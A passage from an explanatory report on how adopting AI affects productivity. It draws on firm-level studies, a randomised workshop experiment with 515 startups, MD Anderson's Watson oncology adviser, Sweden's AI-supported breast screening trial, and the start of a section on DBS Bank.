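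They then tried to remove the influence of each firm's own decision to adopt AI. They matched every European firm with the five most similar American firms in the same industry and size class, based on investment per employee, recent bond or share issues, the introduction of new products or processes, and the use of a formal system for monitoring performance. If at least three of the five American firms used AI, they counted the European firm as an AI user, whether or not it used AI itself. Firms counted as users had 4.1% higher sales per employee, with a plausible range from about 0.4% to 8%. Their value added per employee was 3.4% higher, but this estimate was less certain.

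Aldasoro and colleagues matched European firms to American ones because American firms' use of AI cannot depend on the hidden strengths of a particular European firm. But the matching reintroduces some of those strengths, because within an industry and size class it depends on four traits of the European firm. A firm that innovates and monitors its performance is therefore more likely to count as an AI user, and it may be more productive for those reasons alone. The final comparison adjusted for investment and finances but not for innovation or monitoring, so the result could partly reflect good management. Good management has been a rival explanation since the first studies of computers.

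Employment did not fall in the firms that counted as users, and wages per employee were about 3% higher. The gain in productivity came entirely from larger firms:

| Number of employees | Estimated change in sales per employee |
|---|---|
| 5–9 | −5.9% (not significant) |
| 10–49 | −4.1% (not significant) |
| 50–249 | +4.0% (weakly significant) |
| 250 or more | +7.9% |

### What software, data and training add

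Aldasoro and colleagues also tested directly whether other investments raise the gain from AI. The survey asked firms how much they had spent in the past year on six kinds of investment. For each kind, the table compares the estimated gain from AI in a firm that spent nothing on it with the gain in a firm that spent 1% of its total assets on it.

| Kind of investment | Gain from AI with no spending | Gain with spending of 1% of assets | Is the difference significant? |
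|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3.5% | 9.4% | Yes |
| Software, data, IT networks and websites | 3.0% | 5.4% | Yes |
| Organisation and business processes | 5.0% | 6.2% | No |
| Land and buildings | 3.2% | 3.9% | Yes |
| Machinery and equipment | 4.5% | 4.5% | No |
| Research and development | 6.6% | 6.1% | No |

Spending an extra 1% of a firm's total assets on software and data adds 2.4 percentage points to the gain from AI, and spending an extra 1% on training adds 5.9. This is what we would expect if these investments and AI are complements, and it is the most direct evidence from studies of AI so far that software and data are important. Training seems to matter more, but 1% of total assets is probably a lot for a firm to spend on courses in one year.

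Spending on business processes made no clear difference, but this does not settle whether process redesign helps, because the estimate is imprecise and compatible with an effect larger than that of software. Spending is also a poor measure of redesign. When Ford stopped asking its suppliers for invoices, much of the change lay in deciding who checked what, and a firm may never record such work as an investment.

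The table has other limits. Aldasoro and colleagues tested each kind of investment separately, so they can't tell whether software helps by itself or because firms that buy software also train their staff. They measured spending in the past year, which may not have come before the firms adopted AI. The 3.0% estimate for firms that spent nothing on software could easily be chance, so they also can't tell whether those firms gained anything from AI. The results support the claim that these investments raise the gain from AI, but don't show that they are required.

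### Why the two results differ

The American and European estimates are less contradictory than they look, because the two teams asked somewhat different questions.

| | McElheran and colleagues | Aldasoro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | American manufacturers | European firms in most industries |
| Period | 2012–2017 and 2021 | 2019–2024 |
| Technology | AI that learns, with other analytics counted separately | AI or big-data analytics |
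| Main measure | Total factor productivity | Sales per employee |
| Main estimate | −1.33% for one standard deviation more AI | +4.1% for firms that count as users |

The definition of AI may be the most important difference. The European survey asked to what extent a firm used "big data analytics and artificial intelligence", and its examples included algorithms and software that automates routine office tasks. A factory that forecast its sales with an ordinary statistical model could have answered yes. The American survey would have counted that factory as a user of predictive analytics, as it did 65% of plants, but not necessarily as a user of AI. The European estimate therefore partly measures the value of digitisation.

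In the American data, labour productivity was about 3% higher for each standard deviation increase in a plant's use of descriptive statistics, such as summary tables and dashboards, after allowing for management, size and industry. Predictive analytics made no detectable difference. If European firms with good dashboards reported that they used big-data analytics, one would expect them to show a productivity gain of a few per cent, with or without AI.

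Some of the disagreement also comes from how productivity is measured. If a firm buys a robot and sells more with the same staff, sales per employee rise, but total factor productivity may not, because it counts the robot as an input. Sales per employee can also rise if a firm starts buying parts it used to make. The simple American estimate for labour productivity is a loss of only 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

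Size may explain only part of the difference between the American and European results. The average plant in the American survey had about 170 employees, which would put it in a European size class that gained 4%. Size is a more plausible explanation for the results from the American panel of 55,000 firms. Those firms averaged 344 employees, but their sizes varied enormously, so most must have been far smaller. Small European firms also had negative estimates, though none were statistically significant.

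A firm may also gain from AI that harms the plant where it is installed. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants were about 40% more productive when other plants in the same firm used AI. This figure comes from the same kind of instrument as the 44% loss, so its size is equally doubtful. If the effect is in fact positive, studies of whole firms will find better results than studies of single plants, especially among large firms.

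Finally, the European data are more recent. AI improved between 2017 and 2024, and some of the European firms had probably used it for long enough to get past the early disruption. Neither team can check this, because they don't know when each firm started using AI. Running the European comparison on the American data with the same definition of AI would help, but no one has done so yet.

Other research suggests that the wider definition matters. In a study of 15 countries, Calvino, Costa and Haerle found that the productivity advantage of AI users shrinks after accounting for skills and technology, and that existing digital capabilities explained more of the advantage than AI did (cited in Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*). Firms may need these capabilities to benefit from AI, or the capabilities may just make firms more productive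 whether they use AI or not.

### Profits in the largest American companies

If a J-curve exists, it should also appear in the accounts of large companies. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to score how far about 500 of the largest listed American companies used AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, based on their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. The share of companies scoring 4 or 5, which meant that they used AI in production or had integrated it deeply into the business, rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025.

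Outside the technology sector, companies had profit margins about 3 percentage points lower when they were piloting AI than when they had none, and 13 points higher when they had integrated it deeply. This looks like a J-curve, but the evidence is thin because only 19 non-technology firms reached the top score. The early dip was also no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues allowed for what was happening in each sector in each year. In addition, the scores measure what companies tell investors. Apple, for example, received the lowest score in all ten years even though it uses machine learning in its phones.

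Yu and colleagues found no gain in productivity. At non-technology companies, revenue per employee was about 4% lower than without AI in the exploratory and pilot stages, and almost the same once AI was deeply integrated. Higher margins without higher revenue per employee could come from lower costs, or could mean that profitable companies can afford more AI. Yu and colleagues stress that their results are correlations.

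### Unready industries and incompatible systems

Some conditions for AI may be beyond any one firm's control. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied more than 3,000 listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022. They treated a technical field as ready for AI if many of its patents also fell under AI. Companies gained more from their own investment in AI in ready fields, and the estimates suggest that the investment could lower productivity in unready ones.

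Most of this pattern came from progress in the fields themselves. Companies that moved their own research into readier fields did not clearly benefit. Zeng and colleagues cite drug companies whose early AI projects disappointed because biological data were still scattered or inaccessible, and they advise firms in unready fields to wait. In their main estimates the effect was small, a difference of about 3% of a standard deviation in labour productivity between the least and most ready fields. Patents are also a rather indirect guide to whether a company can get usable data.

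Ferrando and colleagues offer more direct evidence about old systems. In December 2025, the European Central Bank and the European Commission surveyed about 5,000 firms in 12 euro-area countries. Around 70% used AI, but only 7% used it significantly. The rest gave their two main reasons for not using AI, or not using it more. The most common was a lack of AI skills, followed by concerns about data, privacy and ethics, and then incompatibility with existing software or hardware. Managers therefore see old systems as a real obstacle, though not the main one. As with the American factories, some managers who said that AI cost more than it was worth may have been thinking of the cost of replacing those systems.

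Ferrando and colleagues found no overall difference in productivity between firms that used AI and those that did not. In information technology, communications and research, however, even firms that used AI only occasionally were more likely than non-users to report higher productivity. Most of these firms' work was probably digital already, but their staff may also have been better at using AI, and the survey cannot separate these two explanations.

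## An experiment with 515 startups

Few firms will let researchers decide at random whether they reorganise. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) instead randomised which founders learned how other firms had done it, using 515 startups on an online programme at the business school INSEAD. Every startup received the same AI tools. About half of the founders also studied companies that had organised their work around AI, and their startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. Because these founders were chosen at random, the difference is unlikely to be due to good management, which is the rival explanation for most of the results so far.

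### The mapping problem

Kim and colleagues use the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of finding where in its production a firm can gain from AI. People tend to try a new tool on the work they already do. If a clerk at the insurer gets a chatbot, they will probably use it to draft letters to customers. They are much less likely to suggest that small claims skip the supervisor, because approving claims is someone else's job.

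A firm with a mapping problem may never have considered the combination of changes that would pay, whereas the two departments that each tested and rejected one change had at least thought of both. If each of the five steps of a claim can either stay with staff or go to AI, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements. A process with 20 steps has more than a million, not counting those that remove or reorder steps. An example from another firm may save a lot of searching.

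### What the founders studied

The typical startup had a team of four, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. About half had launched a product and 55% had customers, according to Buteau's *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. The researchers registered their plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), as the programme began. They sorted the startups by continent, progress and existing use of AI, and a computer randomly divided each set between a treated group, which totalled 255 startups, and a control group, which totalled 260.

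Both groups received about $25,000 in credits and tools from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, three hours of technical training a week and the chance to pitch to investors. The groups differed in the content of their weekly one-hour workshop. The control group had standard entrepreneurship lessons, such as how to describe an ideal customer and test an idea. The treated group worked through case studies of firms that had reorganised around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after.

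One case was FazeShift, which automates accounts receivable, the work of collecting what customers owe. In the conventional process that Nielsen describes, eight steps alternate between software and clerks. A clerk copies figures from a spreadsheet into an accounting program, checks the bank's website for payments and emails the customer. An AI that drafted the email would speed up only one of these steps. FazeShift had AI gather the figures, match the payments and send the emails, and left the exceptions to people. Much of the clerks' work had been moving data between unconnected programs, so the example involved connecting software as well as redesigning a process.

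### More customers and less demand for capital

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the amounts behind several of the paper's percentages, and Nielsen gives the average number of AI uses in each group.

| | Treated startups compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 instead of 6.1 (+44%) |
| Tasks completed | +12% |
| Chance of acquiring paying customers | +11 percentage points (+18%) |
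| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital wanted | about $220,000 less (−39.5%) |
| Staff wanted | No change |

The result for paying customers is fairly solid because each startup either has them or does not, so one very successful startup cannot skew the figure. An 11-point gain that equals an 18% increase implies that about 61% of the control group acquired paying customers, against 72% of the treated group. With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error is roughly 8 points either way, so the true gain is probably between 3 and 19 points. The fall in demand for capital is also statistically significant at the 5% level.

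The extra tasks were almost all internal, such as building the product or a financial model. Treated founders did no more customer interviews or investor meetings than control founders. This is consistent with AI speeding up the treated founders' own production. It also makes it less likely that the control group fell behind because its lessons led founders to spend time interviewing customers.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by about 26%. This restates the same result, since 2.7 extra uses at 26% each multiply revenue by 1.26^2.7, or about 1.9. The estimate assumes that the workshops affected revenue only through the number of AI uses, which another of the case studies makes doubtful. Ranger, which tests other companies' software, sold its service from the first day and did the work by hand. It then automated the routine parts and put off raising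 money until much later. A founder who copied only the first step would have customers and revenue sooner, and need less outside capital, without using any AI.

### How a few startups can double an average

The workshops raised revenue most among startups in the top 10% by revenue. A few such startups can change the average a lot. Suppose that in a control group of ten startups, seven earn nothing, two earn $5,000 each and one earns $40,000, for an average of $5,000. If the treated group is identical except that its best startup earns $85,000, its average is $9,500, or 1.9 times as high, although the typical startup earns nothing in either group.

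The real groups were much larger, but only about 25 startups in each were above the 90th percentile. The researchers planned to cap financial figures at the 90th and 95th percentiles, which would stop one extraordinary startup from deciding the result but would not make 25 startups as informative as 255. The true ratio could therefore be some way from 1.9, and a founder who attends such a workshop should not expect revenue to double.

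Cheaper experiments may explain why the gains were largest among the top-performing startups. In a third case study, the founder of Ryz Labs gave the same product description to several AI coding tools at once to build several versions. If one version in ten succeeds, a startup that builds three has a 27% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% for a startup that builds one. Most startups would still fail, but more would do very well.

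Kim and colleagues found no larger gains among startups with more early progress or among founders with technical backgrounds, so the top performers were not simply those that began ahead. This contrasts with an earlier experiment that Koning describes in EO's *How Top 1% AI-Native Organizations Actually Make Money*, in which small-business owners in Kenya received advice from ChatGPT over WhatsApp. Those who had been doing well improved, while profits and revenue fell by about 10% among those who had been struggling. Perhaps examples of good uses help people who would otherwise choose badly, although the two groups of entrepreneurs were very different.

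### Ten weeks of founders' reports

The founders reported the data themselves each week for about ten weeks. Independent reviewers checked that each reported use of AI was valid and removed duplicates, but they relied on the founders' descriptions. Treated founders knew that the organisers wanted them to use AI widely, so some may have listed more uses. thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, points out that one listed use was drafting answers for an accelerator application, which has little to do with a startup's production.

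The capital and staff figures are also based on how much investment founders expected to seek and which roles they wanted to fill, not on actual spending or hiring. The Ranger case taught founders that they could raise money later, so the 39.5% fall may partly reflect that lesson rather than savings AI had already produced.

The best-known results, on revenue and demand for capital, were secondary outcomes in the registered plan. The three main outcomes Kim and colleagues listed were the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and survival six months after the programme. Testing 11 unrelated outcomes, about the number in the plan, gives a 43% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level by luck alone. Here several related outcomes improved together, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, but any single figure is less certain. The paper appeared in March 2026,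 too early for the survival results, and it was still preliminary in November, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*.

The plan also listed 585 enrolled startups, 70 more than the paper analyses. Buteau puts the dropout rate at 1.6%, similar in both groups, so most of the 70 must have left the sample earlier. If more weak startups left one group than the other, the comparison would be biased. The nearly equal size of the final groups is somewhat reassuring.

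More basically, the researchers counted tasks without measuring how well the startups did them. thinkingaides applies the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one bad step can ruin a whole product. If each of five steps goes right 90% of the time, all five go right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If an AI that is right 70% of the time takes over one step, the figure falls to 46% (0.9⁴ × 0.7), however fast the AI works. One startup used an AI agent to plan clinical trials, and a mistake in those plans might not come to light within ten weeks.

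### Redesign, but not data or connected systems

Every startup in the experiment had AI, so the experiment measures what the workshops add when a firm already has the tools. Testing whether AI and redesign are complements would also have required startups without AI, to see whether the workshops helped them less. The workshops probably would have, because a firm without AI has little use for lessons on reorganising around it. But Ranger's example of selling a service from the first day could have helped any startup, with or without AI.

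The experiment cannot show whether firms need consistent records or APIs, because these did not differ between the groups. Young companies with four people also have little legacy software and few records that could conflict. An insurer's managers might attend the same workshops, draw up a good plan for handling claims, and then find that the policy system could not supply the data.

It is also unclear how much redesign took place. A startup with a longer list of AI uses may only have added more point solutions. Some startups clearly went further. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field-services startup that rebuilt dispatch, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection as a chain of AI modules. But many of these companies were setting up their processes for the first time, which is easier than changing a process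 that thousands of customers depend on.

The founders could also make such changes on their own authority. At a large insurer, the heads of claims, technology and compliance might all have to agree, and staff would have to keep the old process running in the meantime. An established company may also spend less time building new products, which is where the treated startups found many of their extra uses. McElheran and colleagues also found that, among American factories, AI did more harm at older firms. But a large firm has many more processes to search, so good examples could be worth more to it if it can act on them.

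### Smaller companies with fewer managers

Two of the researchers also studied startups built around AI from the beginning. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, used data on startups from Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and advises new companies, and on other American startups with venture capital. In the Y Combinator sample, AI-native firms had 25% fewer staff than other firms in the same industry and starting period. Managers and entry-level workers each made up a share of staff about 15% lower than at the other firms, yet investors valued the AI-native firms about as highly.

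The raw gap was much larger, 13 workers against 42, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. Most of it therefore reflects differences in industry and age. In the wider sample, AI-native firms were only 12% smaller. The similar valuations are also weaker evidence of productivity than they may seem, because they reflect investors' expectations, which may be too high for anything labelled AI.

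Kim and Koning distinguish between using AI to do a firm's work and building it into what the firm sells. AI-native firms named tools such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in their job advertisements 2.6 times as often as other startups. Naming them did not predict a smaller staff, but building AI into the product did. Buteau, in *the rise of the ai native firm*, gives the example of Gamma, which has a team of about 30 and sells software that makes presentations for millions of users. A design agency that gave every designer an AI assistant would still need to hire more designers as it won more clients.

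The experiment is harder to interpret as a test of process redesign because its workshops encouraged founders to build AI into their products as well as their work. Some of the extra revenue may have come from selling something different. An insurer that wants to settle claims faster can hardly change its product in the same way.

Adopting AI does not generally lead to small teams either. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, studied 21,559 American firms and found that those that invested the most in AI increased employment by roughly 10% after adoption. Two of the three authors work for Ramp, a payments company that supplied the spending data. Firms that were already growing may also have had more money to spend on AI.

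### Willingness to hand over work

Founders who know where AI could help may still not delegate the work to it. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups for *Delegating to AI* (2026), which Buteau summarises. They asked how many more employees each company would need to produce the same output without generative AI. The average answer was 55% more, but the median was 17% and the most common answer was none.

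Founders who had formally built AI into their workflows gave an average estimate of 91%, compared with 24% for founders whose employees used it informally. This agrees with the idea that redesign raises the gain from AI. But the figures are founders' guesses about a hypothetical company, and people who have reorganised their firm around AI may be inclined to think it saves a lot of labour.

To test whether better evidence about AI would change founders' minds, Colaiacovo and Koning randomly showed them either optimistic or pessimistic information about its performance in customer service. The optimistic version raised founders' estimates of how often AI matches a skilled person by about 5 percentage points, and their willingness to let it work alone by about 4. On average, founders gave a 74% chance of assigning the work to a person with AI, against 39% for AI alone. Even founders with similar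 views of AI's ability differed widely in what they would delegate. At the insurer, two managers could agree on how accurate the assessments are and still disagree about whether small claims should go straight to payment.

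## AI in cancer care: a Texas hospital's adviser and Sweden's breast screening

A hospital has to satisfy many more people than a four-person startup before it hands work to AI, and it usually depends on record systems it cannot easily change. Two cancer projects working under these conditions had very different results. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on an AI adviser for doctors that never reached routine use. In Sweden's breast screening programme, researchers added AI and changed the rule for how many radiologists read each woman's X-rays, which cut readings by 44%.

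### Four years and twelve extensions

The Texas project used Watson, IBM's machine-learning and language software. When MD Anderson (2013) announced the project, it presented Watson as part of its mission to eradicate cancer. The system, called the Oncology Expert Advisor, was meant to imitate a consultation with a colleague. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, the project team's paper, lists three functions: summarising a patient's history, suggesting treatments or clinical trials, and advising on the patient's care. The system was mainly meant to help cancer doctors elsewhere offer the standard of care that patients received in Houston.

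Under its original contract with MD Anderson, IBM was to deliver a first version of the adviser within six months for $2.4 million, according to a news report that Russell reads out in *Today*, a podcast by a former hospital technology chief. It would cover only lower-risk myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disease. MD Anderson and IBM extended the contract 12 times, and IBM's fees reached $39.2 million. The dates below come mainly from the trade magazine CIO and Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a critical commentary that quotes the contract and the later audit.

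| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2012 | MD Anderson signs the first contract with IBM |
| 2013 | The project adds five more types of leukaemia to the original disease (after 8 months according to CIO, 18 according to Dinsmore) |
| February 2014 | The university's governing board approves work with outside hospitals |
| About two years after the first expansion | The project adds lung cancer |
| 2016 | MD Anderson replaces its electronic record system |
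| September 2016 | IBM ends support for the pilot and demonstration systems |
| January 2017 | The University of Texas System publishes its audit |

The auditors counted $62.1 million in payments to outside firms. Besides IBM, the main recipient was the consultancy PwC, which received more than $21 million. The true cost was higher because the total leaves out MD Anderson's own staff time and computing, as *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* in Becker's Hospital Review points out.

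For this money, MD Anderson got internal pilots for leukaemia and lung cancer. In September 2016 no doctor was using the tool in routine care and no outside hospital had tried it. The agreement with IBM at the time prohibited using the tool to treat patients, except for testing.

### How much did the new record system matter?

The pilots drew on ClinicStation, MD Anderson's old record system. In 2016 the hospital replaced it with Epic, a widely used commercial system, and the auditors found that no one had adapted the adviser to it. A tool that bases its advice on a patient's history is of little use if it cannot read the current records. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* suggests that this may be the audit's most important finding, since doctors had praised the tool in the Washington Post only 15 months before support ended. One said Watson beat him at putting together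 a patient's history.

The new records system explains why the adviser could not go straight into use in late 2016, but not why a six-month project was still unfinished after almost four years. It also doesn't explain the lack of outside pilots, because the adviser would have needed connections to other hospitals' records systems whatever MD Anderson used.

MD Anderson could presumably have adapted the tool by paying for a connection to Epic, as it had already paid PwC to connect it to clinical databases. It may have declined because it had lost confidence in the project. Routine use would also have been expensive. Under a contract clause that Dinsmore quotes, MD Anderson would have owed IBM about a third of the value it got from Watson, with a minimum of $450,000 a month.

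Lynda Chin, who initially led the project, told the health news site STAT that the team had struggled with messy medical records, fitting the tool into doctors' work and getting enough data from enough hospitals. Dinsmore doubts that messy records were decisive, because the team asked for another $14 million to cover more types of leukaemia when it already knew what the records were like. This objection is weak, since managers often expand projects that are in trouble.

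Chin gave the auditors a different explanation, which is a better reason for caution. She said that outside hospitals had shown little interest and that compliance and security reviews of the cloud database had taken too long. Dinsmore suspects that the hospitals did not want to upload confidential records to the database, but gives no direct evidence. If so, the problem was permission to share data, which neither an API nor matching records would have solved.

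### Procurement failures and medical quality

Most of the audit was about how MD Anderson bought the system. According to Fierce Biotech, the auditors found that the hospital's IT department had not approved the project, that six of seven service agreements were signed without competitive bidding, and that fees were consistently just below the level that required board approval. MD Anderson had also paid contractors whether or not they finished the work originally agreed. William McRaven, the university's chancellor, replied that goals naturally shift in research, but conceded that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised goals.

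These failures are separate from the integration problem, since a hospital can break its purchasing rules and still get a tool that connects to all its systems. The two may have had a common cause here, because an IT department that reviewed the project properly would probably have asked what would happen when the record system changed. But the auditors did not examine how the team had managed or developed the system, so they could not confirm this.

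The auditors also wrote that their report was not an opinion on the tool's "scientific basis or functional capabilities", so headlines about a failed AI doctor went further than the audit. IBM called the project a success, said MD Anderson could probably have deployed it, and cited 90% accuracy in lung cancer decisions. That figure means little unless we know which cases IBM used and what counted as a correct answer.

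There is more evidence about Watson for Oncology, a separate IBM product trained with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a review of 26 studies of that product, reports that its advice matched specialist teams' decisions in from 23% to 96% of cases. Agreement was lower where hospitals had less access to the recommended treatments, so a mismatch was not always a medical error. Still, the range is too wide to safely assume that the Houston adviser was a good tool held back only by the lack of a connection to Epic. If its advice was poor, connecting it would have made matters worse.

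### What changed in the Swedish clinics

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard screening or screening with AI. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard screening group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

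In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. European guidelines recommend this double reading because one person can easily miss a small tumour. Lång (2023), the trial's interim report, cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But it takes a great deal of work, nearly all of it on images of healthy women.

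The AI group went through a different process:

1. The clinic took the usual digital mammogram.
2. An AI system called Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
3. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
4. The radiologists, who also had the AI's help in finding suspicious areas, decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

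The AI never cleared a woman by itself, which matters because its score is imperfect. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past mammograms, the version used in the trial gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under the Swedish rule, a single radiologist would have read the other 12.9% and might still have spotted them. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%. A software update can therefore change which women get a second reader even if the clinic keeps the same rule.

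The other three steps depend on the first. Digital mammography machines save their images in a common medical format, and a screening examination normally consists of the same views of each breast. The AI could therefore work from files the clinics already produced for their radiologists. The Houston adviser, by contrast, needed diagnoses, test results and past treatments from across a patient's record, much of it in doctors' own words. The Swedish sites were unusually uniform even for mammography, because they all used one type of machine and one AI system. A screening programme with several kinds of machine would need to check that a score of 10 means the same on each. The trial could not measure how much the standard images contributed, because both groups had them.

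### Why the score alone saves no readings

A clinic that buys the AI and shows its score to radiologists but keeps double reading saves no readings, however accurate the score is, because each woman still needs two. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes research in which AI was used in roughly this way. In one study, two radiologists read each examination as before, and any that the AI rated above a set level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This can find more cancers but adds work for the radiologists.

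If a share p of women get a second reader, the average number of readings per woman is 1 + p. Compared with two readings for everyone, the saving is

1 − (1 + p)/2 = (1 − p)/2

About one woman in ten got a second reader in the trial, so p was roughly 0.1 and the expected saving was 45%. Sending three in ten to a second reader would reduce the saving to 35%. The saving cannot exceed 50% while a radiologist reads every examination, so better AI could not raise it much above 45%.

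The interim counts are close to this prediction. Among the first 80,033 women, Lång reports 46,345 readings in the AI group, 36,886 (44.3%) fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. Both groups had slightly more readings per woman than the rule implies (1.16 instead of 1.1 in the AI group, and 2.08 instead of 2 in the standard group), perhaps because some difficult cases needed another reading.

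A clinic could save even more readings without AI by giving every woman a single reader, but it would probably miss cancers. For 1,000 women, the four possible combinations are:

| | Two readers for everyone | Fewer readers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2,000 readings | 1,000 readings, with about 0.44 fewer cancers found |
| With AI | 2,000 readings | 1,100 readings, with a second reader where the risk is highest |

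The score and the new rule are therefore complements, because the rule produces the saving and the score makes the rule safe enough to use. However, the trial compared only two of the four combinations, double reading without AI and the new rule with AI. It did not test whether AI with two readers for everyone would have found still more cancers.

### More cancers found, but an uncertain effect between screenings

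Radiologists did not find fewer cancers when AI reduced the number of readings. In the interim analysis they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported a larger difference for the full group in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

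Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

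| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first two rows give the sensitivity. With AI, screening found 6.4 of 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, or 80.5%. The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant.

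Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it. With numbers this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI was not worse by more than a set margin, and it passed that test. Some news reports, including ecancer's, presented the 12% as an established reduction.

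The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, yet doctors diagnosed 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the other. Most of the extra cancers found with AI were therefore not matched by extra interval cancers in the standard group. Some would have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign of real benefit. The next round of screening would be a better test, because if AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, fewer should be left to find in the AI group.

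### What 36,886 fewer readings are worth

The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, not in hours or money. The clinics would save less time if radiologists took longer over each examination because they also had to consider the AI's marks. But each reading would have to take about 80% longer to cancel all the time saved, which seems unlikely.

The saving in hours is modest. If a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, 36,886 readings take about 738 hours, or four to five months of one person's work. That is about 66 seconds for each of the roughly 40,000 women in the AI group at that point. If an hour of a radiologist's time costs £100 (an invented figure), the clinic saves £1.84 per woman, and the AI would have to cost less than that to pay for itself through readings alone. The extra cancers found may well be worth more than the time saved. Slightly more women in the AI group also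 came back for further tests in the interim analysis, 2.2% against 2.0%, and those tests take staff time too.

Still, radiologists are scarce, so a hospital can probably use the hours that AI frees. Gommers said in a news release quoted by AJMC that radiologists could turn to other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times. At the invented insurer, by contrast, saving each clerk an hour was worth nothing until someone found the clerks other work.

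Results from other countries suggest that the benefits extend beyond the Swedish trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when Denmark's national programme introduced AI, radiologists' workload fell by 33.5% and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

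### How far the two cases can be compared

It is tempting to conclude that the Swedish project succeeded because its data were ready and its process was redesigned, and that the Texan one failed because it lacked both. But the projects also differed in other ways:

| | Oncology Expert Advisor | Swedish breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Advise on treatment from a patient's whole history | Score one type of image |
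| Period | 2012–2016 | Screening in 2021–2022, then two years of follow-up |
| Technology | Watson's language and machine-learning software | A neural network for reading mammograms |
| Setting | Internal pilots at one hospital | A randomised trial within a national programme |

Any of these could account for much of the difference in results. Software in 2012 was far worse at reading doctors' notes than current AI models, so a similar adviser built today might be able to read records that Watson could not, though it would still need access to them. A randomised trial also requires its organisers to set the task, the rule and the measure of success in advance, whereas MD Anderson kept adding diseases and lost track of what its contractors had promised.

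The most important difference between the two cases may be the task. Breast screening already had a second reading that clinics could drop for most women, and the savings were simple to count. Treatment advice has no such obvious step to remove, because a doctor still has to see the patient, check the recommendation and take responsibility for it. Even with perfect records and a connection to Epic, MD Anderson would have had to work out which part of its doctors' work the adviser would replace.

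## DBS Bank: rebuilding systems and data before AI

DBS, a Singapore bank and the largest lender in South-East Asia, worked in roughly the opposite order to MD Anderson, which commissioned an AI adviser and then had trouble with records and system connections. DBS began breaking up its old computer systems in 2014, spent much of the next decade connecting systems and sharing data, and had more than 600 AI models by 2022. The bank estimates that AI and data analytics were worth about S$1 billion (US$775 million) to it in 2025.

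DBS's leaders think it mattered that the bank rebuilt its systems and data before turning to AI. In an interview carried by The Edge Singapore, Piyush Gupta, chief executive until March 2025, said many companies had "tried to digitize before they change the fundamentals", and compared this to putting lipstick on a pig. His successor, Tan Su Shan, was still warning against "AI lipstick" in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'AI lipstick' won't work* (2026).

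### Ten years of preparation

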